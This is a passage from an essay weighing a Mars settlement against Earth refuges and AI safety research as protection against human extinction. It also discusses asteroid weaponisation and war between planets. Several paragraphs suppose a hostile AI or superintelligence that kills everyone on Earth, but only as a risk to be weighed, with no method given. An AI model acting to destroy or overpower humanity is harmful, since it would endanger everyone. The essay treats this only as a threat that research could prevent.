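But if q is no higher than e, no value of V can help. Turyshev points out that a more expensive Mars programme then has no advantage on protection alone. This is a serious problem for Mars as a defence against AI. If settlers had a 5% chance of surviving an AI that killed everyone on Earth, and safety research could prevent a tenth of such catastrophes, the research would be the better choice even if both cost the same. A greater danger from AI would only increase its advantage.

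People could pay for both. Mars would then add protection only in catastrophes that the refuges on Earth couldn't survive. Imagine 100 catastrophes that would each kill everyone on Earth as things stand. A Mars settlement would save humanity in 55 of them and a network of shelters in 50, so Mars looks slightly better. But if either would work in 45 of the same cases, adding Mars to the shelters saves humanity in only ten more. q also falls from 55% to 20%, because Earth's population now dies out only in the 50 cases that the shelters can't handle, and Mars would save humanity in ten of those. If the overlap were only 15 cases, Mars would add 40, so it is best to combine shelters with a refuge that has different weaknesses.

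### Why choose Mars anyway?

In his Practical Ethics post defending the settlement of other planets, Anders Sandberg accepts that refuges on Earth would be cheap compared with settling Mars. He was replying to *The Economist*, which had called fear of extinction a poor reason to leave and hiding from it "ignoble". Sandberg answers that villagers in Japan are not being ignoble when they move uphill, above the stones marking past tsunamis. Abandoning others would be ignoble, but the first settlers would take a larger personal risk than the people they left behind.

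Sandberg has a better argument about unknown dangers. Preventing a catastrophe might be more valuable than surviving one, but most prevention works against only one danger. Asteroid tracking does nothing about pandemics, while a refuge might help against a threat that nobody has considered. This is true, but it supports refuges in general, not Mars in particular. Sandberg concludes only that space refuges are "not crazy" and that it is unclear whether they are the best use of the money.

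The philosopher Ian Stoner objects to settlement for a different reason, that it would damage a planet scientists want to study. Stoner doesn't think the threat of asteroids justifies settlement, arguing that the dinosaurs could have survived on Earth if they had been able to keep warm. Gottlieb, in *Space Colonization and Existential Risk*, answers with a thought experiment. Archaeologists find a new pyramid containing a liquid that offers the best hope of curing cancer, but they would have to destroy the pyramid to get it. Gottlieb thinks most people would go ahead even with only a 30% chance of success. Since saving humanity matters more than curing cancer, Gottlieb concludes that settling Mars is acceptable too, even if a colony has only a 30% chance of saving humanity.

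The thought experiment is persuasive about science and survival, but nobody would have a reason to touch the pyramid if a cheaper treatment were just as likely to work. Gottlieb doubts that Earth offers a cheaper option as effective as a Mars colony, because asteroid defences stop only asteroids and Beckstead questions how useful shelters would be. Gottlieb thinks the real alternative to a space programme is a massive series of bunkers with provisions for thousands of years. But a refuge on Earth as self-sufficient as the proposed colony would not need those provisions, and Beckstead's main doubt about AI applies just as much to Mars.

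Gottlieb calls the 30% conservative but doesn't derive it, and grants that a full case for a duty to settle Mars would have to weigh settlement against measures such as reducing nuclear stockpiles. Gottlieb also suggests that settlers could use Mars as a stepping stone, turning its ice into rocket fuel and traveling on to places that protect against more dangers. This is a reasonable argument about the next thousand years, but traveling on from Mars would give no protection from an AI built in this century.

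### Does money for Mars come out of the safety budget?

Comparing costs makes sense only if the same money could go to either option. Sandberg argues that much of the cost of space travel comes from a different "account" than work on reducing risk. Someone who buys SpaceX shares probably would not have funded a bunker on Kerguelen instead. Baum and colleagues similarly suggest that refuges could "piggyback" on space missions that governments or companies were planning anyway. The benefits of a refuge would then have to outweigh only its own extra cost. In the example with a q of 0.9, cutting the cost to a tenth would lower the threshold from 0.25% to 0.025%.

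A commercial programme would pay for rockets, homes and mines that customers would use, but not for the loss-making factories a settlement needs to become independent of Earth. Somebody would have to fund those factories deliberately, with money that could have gone to other ways to protect humanity.

Settling Mars could also add to the danger from AI. Musk expects data centres in space to help pay for a civilisation on Mars, which ties the settlement to the growth of AI. If settlers had little chance of surviving a hostile AI, even a small increase in the danger from AI would cancel the benefit of the settlement. Nobody has shown that the Mars programme would cause such an increase, and income from the data centres might also pay for safety research.

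Some of the spending on a Mars settlement would help people on Earth. A reply to Sandberg's post points out that anyone who learns to run a closed, self-sufficient habitat for Mars could use the same design for refuges here. Those refuges would probably be finished first.

### Could someone aim an asteroid at Earth?

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expanding into space would make humanity's destruction more likely. He warns, for example, that people who can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. Carl Sagan had raised the same worry in *Pale Blue Dot*.

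An attacker would have far more asteroids to choose from than a defender would ever need to deflect, because for every asteroid that hits Earth, a few thousand of the same size pass closer than the Moon. The natural risk of a ten-kilometre asteroid hitting Earth is also only about one in a million per century, so even a small risk of somebody misusing deflection technology could be larger. If the chance that somebody would steer one into Earth were one in 100,000 per century, the technology would create ten times as much danger as it could remove.

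But moving such an asteroid is far beyond anything people have done. Turyshev cites the DART mission, in which NASA crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid about 150 metres across and changed the time it takes to orbit a larger companion by 33 minutes. A ten-kilometre asteroid has roughly 300,000 times the volume. The attacker would have to push it for years or decades, while astronomers watched its path and other countries had time to push it back.

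Deudney's warning applies mainly to a solar system with a large space industry. A town of 1,000 people that struggled to replace its pumps could not divert an asteroid, and a government on Earth could develop the technology without anyone living on Mars. A rich Mars with mines in the asteroid belt would have the equipment. In a war, it might also have a motive to strike Earth that no government on Earth could share, because its own people would live on another planet.

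### Would settlement lead to war between worlds?

The philosopher Émile Torres argues in *Space Colonization and Suffering Risks* (2018) that people who spread through space would evolve into many different species with their own cultures, politics and religions. Torres draws on Thomas Hobbes, the 17th-century philosopher who thought that people without a common ruler live in constant fear of attack. In Torres's view, no government could keep order across the distances of space, so even peaceful civilisations would have to arm themselves against neighbours they could not understand.

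The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019) that war between stars would heavily favour the defenders. An attacking fleet would take years or centuries to arrive, far from its supplies, while the defenders could gather their forces at home. They could also destroy whatever the attackers came to steal, and the galaxy has billions of other, undefended stars.

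Ćirković makes an exception for opponents with hugely unequal technology, which he thinks unlikely between two human groups. This exception covers the hardest case for Mars, because a superintelligence might be far more advanced than the settlers. He also expects anyone trying to spread an ideology between the stars to send signals or self-reproducing software instead of warships. He trusts future defences to stop such an attack, but the distance to Mars would do little to weaken it.

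Torres and Ćirković are mostly arguing about a populated galaxy. Signals cross the solar system in minutes or hours, so Ćirković sees no reason why a colony on Mars would become a separate species and start a deadly war, any more than groups on Earth will. People who want to attack their rivals can already reach them much more easily on Earth. But the advantage he says defenders would have is also much smaller over a six-month flight than over a journey of centuries. In *The nutshell kings* (2022), Ćirković accepts that people could use realistic weapons in a war between planets. He replies that humanity already has weapons that can destroy its habitat, and that this threat will remain as long as everyone lives on one planet.

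The writer Forrest Landry expects societies on Earth and Mars to drift apart in culture and technology until neither can tell what weapons the other has. Each would know that the other might destroy it without warning, so Landry argues that one would eventually strike first.

The light delay is too short to explain such ignorance, since news of a public invention would reach the other planet within 22 minutes, and a spy's report would take no longer. Secrecy could still hide a weapon, as it does between countries now. A fleet would also be visible for months, giving the victim time to prepare to retaliate. But one ship could scatter thousands of warheads and decoys that all arrived together, or release capsules carrying a deadly virus.

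Whether striking first makes sense depends on what would survive the strike. A government that cared only about its own people's survival would strike first only if the chance that the other planet could still destroy them afterward were lower than the chance that it would destroy them if they waited. If those chances are 90% after a strike and 10% without one, waiting is much safer. Submarines and hidden missiles make it likely that a planet could still retaliate, and so would months of warning. Landry's fear would be reasonable if a new weapon could disarm a whole planet in minutes.

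This makes war an unlikely way for a first settlement to endanger humanity. The settlers could not disarm Earth, and a government on Earth could defeat them by stopping the supply ships. Even a war that killed all of them would leave humanity no closer to extinction than if they had never gone. To cause extinction, a war would have to kill everyone on both planets. If a settlement otherwise lowered the risk of extinction by 0.5 percentage points, the chance of such a war would have to exceed 0.5% to outweigh the benefit.

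The danger could grow quickly with more worlds, because the number of pairs of possible enemies rises from one with two worlds to 45 with ten. If each pair had an independent 0.1% chance of a major war in a century, the chance of at least one among ten worlds would be about 4.4%. Most of these wars would probably spare the other eight worlds, but a weapon that could copy itself and spread might harm them too.
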